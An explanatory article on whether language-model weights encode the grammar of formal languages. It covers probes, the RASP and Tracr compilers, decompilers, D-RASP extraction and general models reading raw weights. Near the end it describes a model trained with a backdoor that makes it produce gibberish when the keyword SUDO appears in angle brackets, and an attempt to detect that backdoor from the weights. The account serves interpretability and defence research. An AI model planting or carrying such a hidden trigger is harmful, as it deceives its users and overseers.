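# Grammar in the weights of language models: evidence from formal and strongly regular languages

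## What it means for weights to contain a grammar

A language model is a computer program that reads text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It can write by repeatedly picking a word according to those probabilities and adding it to the text. Most language models today are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer's behaviour depends on many numbers called weights (or parameters), and nobody programs rules of grammar into it. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them slightly, over a great many examples, so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. After training, the weights stay the same for every text.

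If such a network continues every sentence grammatically, the rules must be in its weights in some form, because training changed nothing else. But the same argument applies to a network that has merely memorised a long list of sentences. To be interesting, the claim that weights contain a grammar has to mean something stronger, namely that one can write down an identifiable part of the weights, or a quantity computed from them, as the rule, and that the network's output depends on it.

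English is poorly suited to testing whether a network's weights contain a grammar, because linguists have no complete list of its rules to compare with the network. Formal languages avoid this problem because their rules are fully specified.

### Languages with known rules

A formal language is a set of strings over some alphabet, defined by exact rules. Most useful formal languages are infinite but have very short definitions, and they differ in how much a reader has to remember to check whether a string belongs.

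In a strictly local language, a fixed number of preceding symbols determines what may come next. One example is the language of strings with one or more a's, then one or more b's, then one or more c's, such as `aabbbc`. Only the last symbol matters here. An a can be followed by another a or a b, a b by another b or a c, and a c by another c or the end of the string.

A regular language is one that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. The binary strings with an even number of 1s, such as `10010`, form a regular language. A machine with two states (even so far, odd so far) can recognise such strings of any length. A fixed window is not enough, because a long run of 0s can push the last 1 out of any window.

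A context-free grammar consists of rules that rewrite a symbol into a sequence of symbols. The rules S → aSb and S → ab produce strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as `aaabbb`, and the rewriting steps define a tree for each string. No finite-state machine recognises this language, because the number of a's to remember has no upper limit. The Dyck language of correctly nested brackets, with strings such as `(()())`, is also context-free. Limiting the depth of nesting makes it regular, because only finitely many combinations of open brackets are then possible.

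*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines learning such a language in a way that suits next-word prediction. A valid prefix is any string that can be completed into a member of the language, and each valid prefix has a set of permitted next symbols. A model has learned the language with error at most ε if, after every valid prefix, it gives the forbidden symbols a total probability of no more than ε.

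This is a lenient standard. In the a-b-c language, a model that started with an a and then repeated the last symbol forever would have an error of zero but never finish a string. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), gives a stricter definition. A model generates a string only if it gives every symbol in the string at least some minimum probability, and the strings it generates must be exactly those in the language. The repeating model fails this definition because it generates no complete strings.

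Theoretical results on which languages transformers can handle also seem to contradict each other. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) cites a 2020 proof by Hahn that transformers can recognise neither the language of strings with an even number of 1s nor the language of balanced brackets of two types. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) prove that transformers with infinitely precise numbers can simulate finite-state machines, machines with a stack, and even Turing machines, the standard model of a general computer. Strobl and colleagues attribute such contradictions to different assumptions, for instance about numerical precision and about whether the model may write out intermediate steps before it answers. These theorems concern what some choice of weights could do, so experiments are needed to find out what training puts into the weights.

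### One layer, matrix by matrix

A transformer turns each token of its input (a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol) into a vector, changes the vectors, and turns the result into scores for the next token. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) sets out the equations for small models. In a one-layer model, the computation has five steps.

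1. The embedding matrix E holds one column of numbers per token, and the matrix P one column per position. The vector at position i starts as the sum of the two: x_i = E(token at i) + P(i).
2. The matrices W_Q and W_K produce a "query" from the vector at position i and a "key" from the vector at each position j up to i. Their product is a score, s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. The softmax function (raise e to each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into fractions a_ij that add up to 1.
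3. The matrix W_V determines what travels from one position to another. The vector x_i becomes x_i + Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j.
4. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets negative numbers to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the vector.
5. The unembedding matrix U holds one row per token. The score of a possible next token is the product of its row with the final vector, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

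Real models stack many layers and run several copies of steps 2 and 3, called attention heads, side by side. They also use layer normalisation, which these equations leave out, to rescale the vectors between steps. Every step adds its result to a vector called the residual stream.

All the matrices here are weights. The vectors x_i, the scores s_ij and the fractions a_ij are activations, which the network computes for each input. Weights and activations are easy to confuse in attention. A picture of which word attends to which in a sentence shows activations for that sentence. The query-key matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, is the part of the weights used to compute these activations for any sentence.

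### A grammar of three words

A simple example is a language with only the words *the*, *dog* and *sees*, in which an article is followed by a noun, a noun by a verb and a verb by an article. The language consists of every stretch of *the dog sees the dog sees …*, starting and stopping anywhere. The last word alone determines the next, so the network doesn't need positions, attention or an MLP. With those matrices set to zero, the computation reduces to the product UE. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this a zero-layer transformer and note that it can at best approximate a table of how likely each word is to follow each other word.

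Vectors of two numbers are enough. Place the three embeddings in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

- *the* = (1, 0)
- *dog* = (−1/2, √3/2)
- *sees* = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Now give each word, as its row of U, the embedding of the word that comes before it. The row for *dog* is (1, 0), because *the* precedes *dog*. The row for *sees* is the embedding of *dog*, and the row for *the* is the embedding of *sees*. To get a score, multiply matching coordinates and add. After *the*, the word *dog* scores 1·1 + 0·0 = 1, while *sees* scores (−1/2)·1 + (√3/2)·0 = −1/2. In general two vectors of length 1 give the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical vectors and −1/2 at 120 degrees. So the nine entries of UE are:

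| Score of the next word | after *the* | after *dog* | after *sees* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| *dog* | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| *sees* | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

That is the grammar, read directly from the weights without running any text through the network. The scores are still too close together, since a softmax over 1, −1/2 and −1/2 gives the permitted successor a probability of only about 69%. Multiplying U by 6 changes the scores to 6, −3 and −3, which raises that probability to e⁶/(e⁶ + 2e⁻³) = 1/(1 + 2e⁻⁹), or about 99.975%. The error, as Nandakumar and colleagues define it, is then 0.00025 for texts of any length, because the calculation uses only the last word.

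### The same grammar in other numbers

A quarter turn of the plane sends (x, y) to (−y, x). If we apply it to the embeddings and to the rows of U, the embedding of *the* becomes (0, 1), that of *dog* becomes (−√3/2, −1/2) and that of *sees* becomes (√3/2, −1/2). All twelve entries of E and U change, but the table stays the same. If R is the rotation, the new product is (URᵀ)(RE), which equals UE because RᵀR is the identity.

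In the original network, the first coordinate is 1 for the article and −1/2 for the noun and the verb, so a researcher might have named it the article coordinate. After the quarter turn, the article's first coordinate is 0, halfway between those of the noun and the verb. The name depended on the choice of axes, which has no effect on what the network does.

The same trick works on a full transformer if we rotate the residual stream together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* on a model with 200 million parameters, after changing its normalisation step to treat all directions alike. Randomly rotating all the matrices changed the model's prediction error by much less than the difference between training runs from different random starting points.

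However, they also found that some coordinates do stand out in ordinary training. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the standard training procedure, which rescales its adjustments one coordinate at a time. Models that they trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so the network doesn't need these outliers. An outlier coordinate in a trained model may therefore be a by-product of training and unrelated to any rule.

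Rotation is not the only change to the weights that leaves the model's outputs the same. Inside an attention head, one can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix and undo the change in W_K. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) compares this kind of redundancy to the gauge symmetries of particle physics, where many descriptions represent one physical state. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the transformer's symmetries component by component, and *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes rewriting transformers to remove the redundant coordinates. Even UE is slightly underdetermined, because adding the same number to every score in a column doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

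So certain products of weight matrices have a fixed meaning, even though single weights do not. For attention, Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E gives a score for every pair of tokens, and U W_V E gives the effect of each attended token on the score of each possible next token. Positions add further tables of the same kind. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues read such tables from small models of ordinary text with one attention layer and no MLP, and could predict specific mistakes from them. Because one table determines which earlier word gets attention and the other determines what that word promotes, a single head that makes both *keep … in mind* and *keep … at bay* more likely must also make *keep … in bay* and *keep … at mind* more likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, which is readable in principle but far too many for anyone to take in. With a formal language of five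 or ten symbols, the same table fits on a page.

Two sets of weights can also give the same scores yet differ in a way that no change of coordinates removes. Suppose we keep the original three embeddings but use each word's *own* embedding as its row of U. The product UE now gives the highest score to a repetition of the present word. Suppose we then switch on the MLP and have it add what is needed to turn each vector by 120 degrees, for which four hidden units are enough. The vector for *the* becomes the vector for *dog*, so *dog* scores 1 and the others −1/2, exactly as before.

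This network agrees with the first one on every string, but anyone who read only UE would conclude that every word in the language repeats itself. UE covers only one path from input to output, and reading a grammar from weights requires accounting for every path the network uses.

### Judging a claim that a network holds a rule

Evidence about grammar in networks varies a good deal in strength, and the answers to four questions account for most of the variation:

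1. Did the researchers find the rule in the weights, in the activations or only in the behaviour?
2. Did they check it by intervening in the network?
3. Would another training run hold the rule in the same way?
4. Does the stated rule cover all inputs, or only those tested?

Behaviour alone can establish that a network follows a rule, but not how, as the two three-word networks show. Activations provide more evidence, and researchers usually study them with a probe, which is a simple classifier. They run sentences through the network, record the activations, and train the probe to predict some property from them, such as whether the current word is a noun. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about that property.

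A linear probe can identify nouns perfectly even in a network that contains no grammar. In the three-word network, the embeddings are the corners of a triangle, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the other two, so a linear probe for nouns would classify every word correctly. It would also do so in an untrained network with random embeddings, because three random points in a plane almost never lie on one line.

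Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this problem and the remedies for it. One is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Another, due to Hewitt and Liang in 2019, is a control task: assign labels to words at random, train a probe on those, and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. They found that linear probes usually keep a good margin, while more complex ones often do nearly as well on the random labels, which suggests that they memorise. (In the three-word case even the linear probe has a margin of zero.)

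Controls of this sort do not show whether the network *uses* the information. Early experiments on this question gave mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) adjusted a model's activations in the direction indicated by a probe for subject-verb agreement, and the model got better at sentences that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased properties such as parts of speech from activations and found that removing a property could make little difference to the model's predictions, even if the property was easy to probe for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by a large group of interpretability researchers, argues that probes should serve only to generate hypotheses for other methods to confirm.

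A probe can also find only what its designer chose to look for. This is a limitation even for a formal language whose rules are known, because different grammars can generate the same language. The rules S → SS, S → (S) and S → nothing produce the same bracket strings as S → (S)S and S → nothing, but with different trees. A probe for the symbols of one grammar could fail on a network whose internal structure follows the other.

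An intervention changes or removes part of the network and compares the output with the original. When the MLP is removed from the second three-word network, the network starts to repeat each word. The first network has no MLP, and its output comes entirely from the direct path UE. Intervention therefore separates two networks that we could not distinguish by their behaviour. However, Sharkey and colleagues point out that it can push a network into states that never occur in normal running, which makes odd output hard to interpret.

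The rotation argument helps separate serious differences between repeated training runs from trivial ones. If two runs differ only by a rotation, they encode the rule in the same way, and comparing products such as UE will confirm this. Runs that differ as the three-word networks do have learned different mechanisms for the same language. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely in networks trained on balanced brackets.

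In the first three-word network, we can settle coverage for all strings by arithmetic on the table UE. Results on trained networks seldom come with such a proof. Huang and colleagues translate trained transformers into programs in a dialect of RASP, a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. Each program applies to strings of any length that the network can take, but the evidence that it matches the network comes from random samples of strings of up to 150 symbols, about three times the length used in training. Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful if, on at least 90% of the sampled strings, it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that matters for the task.

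## Known programs compiled into weights, and attempts to read them back

We wrote the grammar into the previous section's three-word network by hand. A compiler can do this automatically for longer sets of rules. Compiled networks are a useful control because we know the rules are in the weights, so we can test whether someone who sees only the weights can recover them.

### Rules as a RASP program

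Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Two variables exist from the start: `tokens` holds the symbol at each position, and `indices` holds the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A program builds further variables with three kinds of operation:

- An elementwise operation computes the value at a position from other values at the same position. For example, `tokens == "("` gives 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. In a transformer this is work for the MLP.
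- `select` compares every position with every other position and records for which pairs a condition holds. `select(indices, indices, <=)` picks out, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. It corresponds to the attention scores.
- `aggregate` gives each position the average of some variable over the positions selected for it. It corresponds to the step in which attention moves information.

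This program counts opening brackets:

```
before = select(indices, indices, <=)
opens  = aggregate(before, tokens == "(")
first  = aggregate(before, indices == 0)
count  = opens / first
```

Because `aggregate` only produces averages, `opens` is the fraction of symbols so far that are opening brackets. Exactly one position has index 0, so `first` is 1 divided by the number of symbols so far. Dividing by it turns the fraction into a count. On the input `(()` the variables have these values:

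| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | ( | ( | ) |
| `opens` | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| `first` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| `count` | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The program can count closing brackets the same way. A string with one type of bracket is balanced if the count of closing brackets never exceeds the count of opening ones and the two are equal at the end. So with a few more lines, the program recognises a Dyck language.

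### From the program to the weights

In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Tracr reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable. A variable with a fixed list of values, such as `tokens` or `indices`, gets one direction per value. A numerical variable, such as `opens`, gets a single direction, and the coordinate along it gives the variable's value.

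Suppose we want to compute `opens` for strings of up to four brackets. We need two coordinates for `tokens`, four for `indices`, one for the result of `tokens == "("` and one for `opens`, eight in all. The operations then become weights as follows:

1. For `tokens == "("`, an MLP writes a 1 into the comparison's coordinate at every opening bracket.
2. For `select`, the query-key matrix has a large number, say 100, wherever the key's index is at most the query's index, and 0 everywhere else. The softmax then gives each selected position e¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as any other, so the selected positions share the attention equally for all practical purposes.
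3. For `aggregate`, the matrix W_V is zero except for a single entry, which carries the comparison's coordinate over to the coordinate for `opens`. The attention fractions do the averaging.

Tracr supports most but not all of RASP. For example, it has no general way to divide one computed number by another, and provides counting as a built-in operation instead. It also requires the vocabulary and maximum length in advance, because every index needs its own direction. So although the RASP program above counts brackets in a string of any length, the compiled network only works up to the chosen limit.

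### Decompilers that learn from examples

Anyone who has Tracr's list of directions can read the program straight from the matrices. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) tested whether a second neural network could learn to do this without the list.

The training data were easy to produce. A generator wrote random RASP programs by applying random operations to variables from a pool and returning the results to the pool. Tracr compiled the programs, which eventually gave about 550,000 pairs of weights and code. The decompiler was also a transformer, with roughly a thousand times as many weights as the networks it could decompile. It took in a list of weight matrices, each flattened into a row of numbers and labeled with its type, layer and attention head, and produced the program one token at a time.

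The decompiler reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote computed the same function as the original. Exact reproduction is a strict test because equivalent programs can order independent lines differently or use different operations. For example, a count is never negative, so taking its absolute value and replacing negative numbers with zero both leave it unchanged. The higher figure is therefore the better measure of whether the decompiler recovered the rules, although some random programs are trivial and return the same empty value for every input.

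### Why compiled weights are easier to read

When Tracr compiles a program that selects positions with equal indices, the query-key matrix has a diagonal line of large numbers. The condition `<=` in the bracket program produces a triangle instead. Most other entries are zero, and each block of weights performs one function.

These patterns depend on Tracr's choice of axes, and a rotation like the one in the previous section would erase the lines and triangles. A decompiler trained only on networks that use Tracr's axes can't be expected to handle this, and ordinary training doesn't use those axes. A trained network may also store several variables in overlapping directions, and it may not have an equivalent short program. So a 70% success rate on compiled networks is weak evidence of the rate to expect on trained ones. To get programs from trained networks, researchers have searched for a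 matching program in the dialect D-RASP, and have constrained training so that the result always converts to code, as in Transformer Programs.

### A general-purpose model as the reader

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced language model. They printed the weights of small trained networks as rows of numbers and asked Astra in plain English what the networks were for. Without any tools, Astra named the right game for all four game-playing networks. It also repaired a network that steered a simulated car into a ramp, where the car stalled. After Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises the blog post's eight experiments and then repeats them with a different model.

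Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated some of this work in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra again named all four games in each of three runs. Its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the numbers within each matrix, which shows that its answers came from the weights.

But they came mostly from the first layer. Each input to these networks stands for one kind of object on one square of a 10×10 board. If an object never appears on a square during training, the weights for that input keep their small starting values. A plot of first-layer weight sizes is therefore a rough map of the game, in which a person can recognise the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

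To find out whether Astra could recover more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games. In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that otherwise does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In the second game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it, and Astra never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. In the third, "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra inferred this in one run of three, because both actions had strong weights although the player never left the middle row. The equivalent for a formal language would be recovering the alphabet but missing most of the rules.

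Astra was far better at reading networks that it had written itself. The MIT researchers had also asked it to write weights for a Breakout network from scratch, in a single reply and without running any code. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave a Breakout network of this kind to two agents, one running on Astra and one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and told them not to run it. Each agent rewrote the network as a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. Two hidden units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. Even when the researchers withheld all information about the game, the agents produced programs that matched the network's outputs.

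This result is similar to Thurnherr and Riesen's, but with a general-purpose reader instead of a specialised one. Astra seems to design a strategy and then translate it into weights, which Goworek and colleagues compare to what Tracr does. Astra set about 4% of the weights in the network it wrote, and their median size is 10. A network that learned the game by trial and error uses nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08. Astra's networks were right only about 50% of the time at recognising handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program behind it. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%, and a trained network of the same size gets 97%.

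### How close the tests come to grammar

One of the MIT experiments did involve the structure of text. Takehi and colleagues used three transformers that predict text one character at a time, trained on English, Python code and Japanese in Latin letters. They removed the embedding and unembedding matrices and gave Astra the four middle layers. Astra named the training language correctly in both attempts on each model. It also listed all the attention heads that copy earlier text, and no others. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, such a head makes B more likely after the next A.

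Copying is useful in any language with repetition, so finding these heads reveals nothing specific to Python's grammar. The experiment also removed the matrices that connect the model's rules to particular symbols. Without one of these, the embedding matrix E, nobody can compute the attention table Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E. Astra's task did not include stating a rule.

Even the correct names of the languages are hard to interpret. When Kundu ran the same test on three new models with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, whichever language the model had learned, though its list included the right copying head every time. Claude could evidently find a mechanism by multiplying matrices, but its answer about the training text was a guess. Astra's six correct answers out of six are unlikely to be luck, but two attempts per model is a small test.

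Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar split with image classifiers. Claude noticed that the ten outputs of one network fell into two groups, which were vehicles and animals, and recognised the well-known dataset behind them. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, Claude still found the two groups in their new places but named the classes in the dataset's usual order, so every name was wrong. The same control would work for a grammar. Balanced brackets are as familiar to a language model as any famous dataset, so a fair test would rename the symbols or alter a rule and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

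Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University who had no part in the MIT work, raised a related concern in the Hindustan Times. He thinks Astra can probably do these things only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did them. The copying heads fit this explanation, since Astra found them with the matrix products that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, although nobody had mentioned that work to it. The answer can still be correct, but this suggests that Astra was applying a known method to a mechanism already described in the literature, which is easier than working out an unfamiliar one.

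Editing a network is an intervention, but a successful edit doesn't identify where the network holds a rule, because very different edits can improve the same model. Astra raised the score of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. The edit weakened the model's tendency to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Kundu got a slightly larger improvement with Claude by changing different weights. Claude's edits rescaled the last normalisation step, which makes the model's choice of words more random, and adjusted the scores of two tokens. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra search for an edit to the same model three times, with gains of 29, 5 and 27 percentage points. The 29-point edit changed 1,023 weights, while the 27-point edit changed almost two million. In *WeightBench*,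 Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several models on 42 tasks and concluded that they cannot yet patch language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one.

The most direct test of reading a rule from a trained language model came from a security experiment. Goworek and colleagues trained a model with 190 million weights to produce gibberish whenever the keyword SUDO appears in angle brackets. This is a rule about what follows what, and it is much simpler than anything in English grammar. They then gave Astra the weights of this model and of a clean one as text, with no way to run code. Astra identified the altered model in all ten runs, but it never found the keyword or described what the model would do. It relied on a handful of rare tokens whose embeddings had moved away from their starting values only in the altered model, and it mistook these tokens for the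 trigger. Training on the gibberish had probably moved their embeddings, because the gibberish contained tokens from the entire vocabulary, including rare ones.

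## Languages with local rules: a transition table recovered from a trained transformer

Decompilers and language models read compiled or hand-written weights far better than trained weights. Huang and colleagues worked with trained transformers and recovered the complete rules of a formal language from some small ones. One of these languages, a⁺b⁺c⁺d⁺e⁺, extends the a-b-c language by two letters. Its strings contain one or more of each letter from a to e, in alphabetical order, as in `aabcccdee`.

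### A grammar in one matrix

The network for this language has one layer, one attention head and a residual stream of 16 numbers. Huang and colleagues trained it on valid strings of up to 50 symbols. They trained it to mark every symbol as permitted or forbidden at each position, rather than to give probabilities for the next symbol, because a formal language doesn't specify how often each string occurs. To do this, they replaced the final softmax with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns each score s into a number between 0 and 1 regardless of the other scores. A positive score gives more than 1/2 and counts as "permitted".

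On test strings of up to 150 symbols, the trained network marked every symbol correctly at every position. The program extracted from it has two lines:

```
logits1    = project(inp=token, op=A)
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The variable `token` holds the current symbol, and `project` looks up that symbol's scores in the matrix A. For the program to be right, the entries of A must have these signs:

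| Next symbol | after start | after a | after b | after c | after d | after e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| b | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| c | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| d | − | − | − | + | + | − |
| e | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| end | − | − | − | − | − | + |

Each column lists the permitted successors of one symbol, so the table is the whole grammar.

The transition table, like the one for *the dog sees*, comes from UE, the product of the unembedding and embedding matrices. The trained network also has a layer normalisation step just before U. A fixed matrix L can stand in for this step, so the table becomes ULE. A softmax leaves a small ambiguity in UE, because adding the same number to every score in a column doesn't change its output. The sigmoid removes this ambiguity, because that addition could turn a forbidden symbol into a permitted one.

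Huang and colleagues replaced the contributions of the network's attention head and MLP with constants, and the remaining program still gave the same answers as the original network on all the strings they sampled. This ruled out the possibility that those components did all the computation, as the MLP did in the second three-word network. They also trained A further, which pushed its entries towards zero and towards whole numbers, so the published matrix is a tidied version of the product.

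This network contains a grammar in the strong sense, with good coverage. The program uses only the current symbol, so checking six columns proves it correct for strings of any length, though its agreement with the network is supported only by samples. This is also about as easy as a grammar can get. Anyone could produce the same table by noting which symbols occur next to each other in the training strings.

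The method gave similar tables for other tasks. For strings of repeated `10`, the program again maps the current symbol to its permitted successors. For strings of only 1s, the program's output is constant, because another 1 and the end of the string are always permitted. A successor table also appeared inside a larger program, for a task in which the network receives two numbers, such as 12 and 16, and has to count from the first to the second. A matrix acting directly on the current number maps 12 to 13, 13 to 14 and so on, while attention to the two given numbers determines where to start and stop.

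### Rewriting attention as tables

Most languages need attention, and then UE is not enough. Huang and colleagues therefore rewrite the whole network in terms of symbols and positions, which don't change when someone rotates the residual stream. Their language for this is called D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. Like RASP, it starts with one variable for symbols and one for positions, but each value is a list of zeros with a single 1 in it. The list `token(i)` has one entry per symbol of the alphabet, and `pos(i)` has one entry per possible position. The vector that enters the first layer at position i is then

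x_i = E·token(i) + P·pos(i).

If we insert this sum into the attention score x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j and multiply out, we get four terms, each with its own fixed matrix:

| Matrix | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E | each current symbol against each earlier symbol |
| Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P | each current symbol against each earlier position |
| Pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E | each current position against each earlier symbol |
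| Pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P | each current position against each earlier position |

A head that always attends to the previous symbol, for example, needs only the last of these terms, with large numbers one step off the diagonal. In D-RASP each term is a `select` line, so a first-layer head starts with four. `select` returns a score, whereas in the original RASP it returned yes or no. `aggregate` adds up the scores and applies a softmax, as a transformer does.

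What the head passes on splits up in the same way:

Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j = W_V E · Σ_j a_ij token(j) + W_V P · Σ_j a_ij pos(j)

The sum Σ_j a_ij token(j) lists the share of attention that each symbol received. If the head attends equally to all positions, this is a histogram of the string so far. The sum becomes a new variable, and the matrix U W_V E determines how it affects the scores of the next symbol. Later layers work the same way with longer products of matrices. An MLP becomes an `element_wise_op`, which can apply any function to the variables at one position.

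Strings in the language {a,b}\*d{b,c}\* consist of any number of a's and b's, then one d, then any number of b's and c's. A b can therefore come before or after the d. In the extracted program, attention goes to the d if there is one, so the aggregated list records whether the d has occurred. One table then maps this list to the allowed next symbols, which are a, b or d before the d has occurred, and b, c or the end of the string afterwards. This network also had one layer and one head, and its program agreed with it on essentially all the sampled strings.

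### Layer normalisation and the translation theorem

Layer normalisation gets in the way of this splitting. It transforms a vector x into

(x − x̄) / √(σ² + ε) · γ + β,

where x̄ is the mean of the vector's coordinates, σ² is their variance, ε is a tiny constant and γ and β are weights. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the contribution of a symbol changes with everything else that happens to be in the residual stream. Huang and colleagues replace the formula with (x − x̄)γ′ + β, in which γ′ is the same for every input. They call it the linear layer norm assumption that this replacement hardly affects the network's outputs. It isn't far-fetched, since Baroni and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can do almost as well without the varying divisor after some extra training. But it does fail for many networks.

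If the assumption holds exactly, every transformer built like GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) has a D-RASP program with the same outputs, and the program's matrices can be computed from the transformer's weights with formulas like those above. Huang and colleagues prove this layer by layer, showing that a weighted sum of the program's variables always equals the residual stream.

The theorem also applies to a transformer with random weights, so it is not evidence that a network holds a simple rule. The exact program can also be very long. With four heads per layer, it has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network. It grows this much because each layer creates new variables from all the existing ones. With four heads, the number of variables rises from 2 to 20, then 200, then 2,000 over the first three layers. `select` lines compare variables in pairs, so the fourth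 layer alone requires 4 × (2,000² + 2,000), or about 16 million, lines.

Huang and colleagues trained networks of both sizes to find the most frequent letter in a string, and both programs shrank to the same three lines. The attention head computes a histogram of the string, which serves directly as the scores, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. The drop from 16,201,616 lines to 3 exaggerates the simplification, because most of those lines reflect a wordy notation. A four-layer network with vectors of 256 numbers has only about three million weights. The more informative result is that a network with four layers and sixteen heads learned to do the task with a single average.

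### How the program gets shorter

To shorten a program, Huang and colleagues attach a gate to every connection between parts of the network. When a gate closes, a constant takes the place of whatever flowed through the connection. The constant is the same at every position of every string, so it carries no information about the input. Training sets all the gates together to minimise

(difference between the outputs of the original and the pruned network) + λ · (number of open connections).

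The number λ is the penalty for each connection. Training also sets the constants and the fixed factors for layer normalisation. Pruning first removes connections between whole heads and MLPs, then separate paths within the surviving connections, and finally single query-key products, so the 16 million lines never have to be written out. Huang and colleagues repeat this with many values of λ and keep the shortest program that agrees well enough with the network. *Decompiling Transformers*, an interactive website by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, lets readers compare the longer and shorter programs for each network.

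The next step replaces matrices of numbers with readable conditions from a small library. The identity matrix becomes `k==q` ("attend to the same symbol"), and a shifted identity matrix becomes `k==q-1` ("attend to the previous position"). The library for MLPs includes an operation that keeps only the largest entry of a list. About a third of the attention and output matrices in the published programs match something in the library, but only 19% of the MLPs do. For the rest, a person has to work out the rule from the numbers. In the sorting network, for instance, attention is strongest on numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the MLP picks the number with the most attention. When no larger number is left, the attention spreads out, which makes the MLP output the end marker.

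A decompilation counts as a success if the program matches the network on at least 90% of sampled strings. For formal languages, a string matches only if the program and the network permit the same set of symbols at every position, which makes the test strict. If disagreements were independent, a program that passed with strings of 150 symbols would have to agree with the network at about 99.93% of positions. Huang and colleagues say that they chose the threshold by common sense. They apply it before adding the readable conditions, and that last step can reduce agreement. It fell from 94% to 86% for one counting program, and from 92% to 80% for one program for the interleaved majority task (finding the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings).

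If a network is nearly always right, high agreement is weak evidence about its internals, because any correct program would also agree with it. These programs are linked to the weights by how they were derived, but the link is imperfect. Tidying the matrices, for example, favors correct answers to the task, whatever the network itself would answer. For brackets nested up to twelve deep, the final steps raised the program's accuracy from 92% of strings after pruning to 100%.

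### Which networks yielded programs

The experiments covered 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, counting and copying, and 17 regular languages. All training strings had at most 50 symbols, and Huang and colleagues count a network as generalizing if it makes no mistakes on at least 90% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols.

For eight of the algorithmic tasks they found networks that generalize, and they decompiled a network for each. The other three tasks were binary addition, deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, and copying strings with repeated symbols. No network generalized on these, and decompilation failed for all three. The regular languages gave a more mixed result. (A star means any number of repetitions, including none.)

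| Result | Languages |
|---|---|
| Generalized and decompiled (9) | `1*`; `(10)*`; `0*1*0*1*`; `(aa)*`; a⁺b⁺c⁺d⁺e⁺; `{a,b}*d{b,c}*`; brackets up to depth 2, 4 and 12 |
| Generalized, not decompiled (5) | binary strings without `000`; `(aaaa)*`; `(abab)*`; `{0,1,2}*02*`; brackets up to depth 3 |
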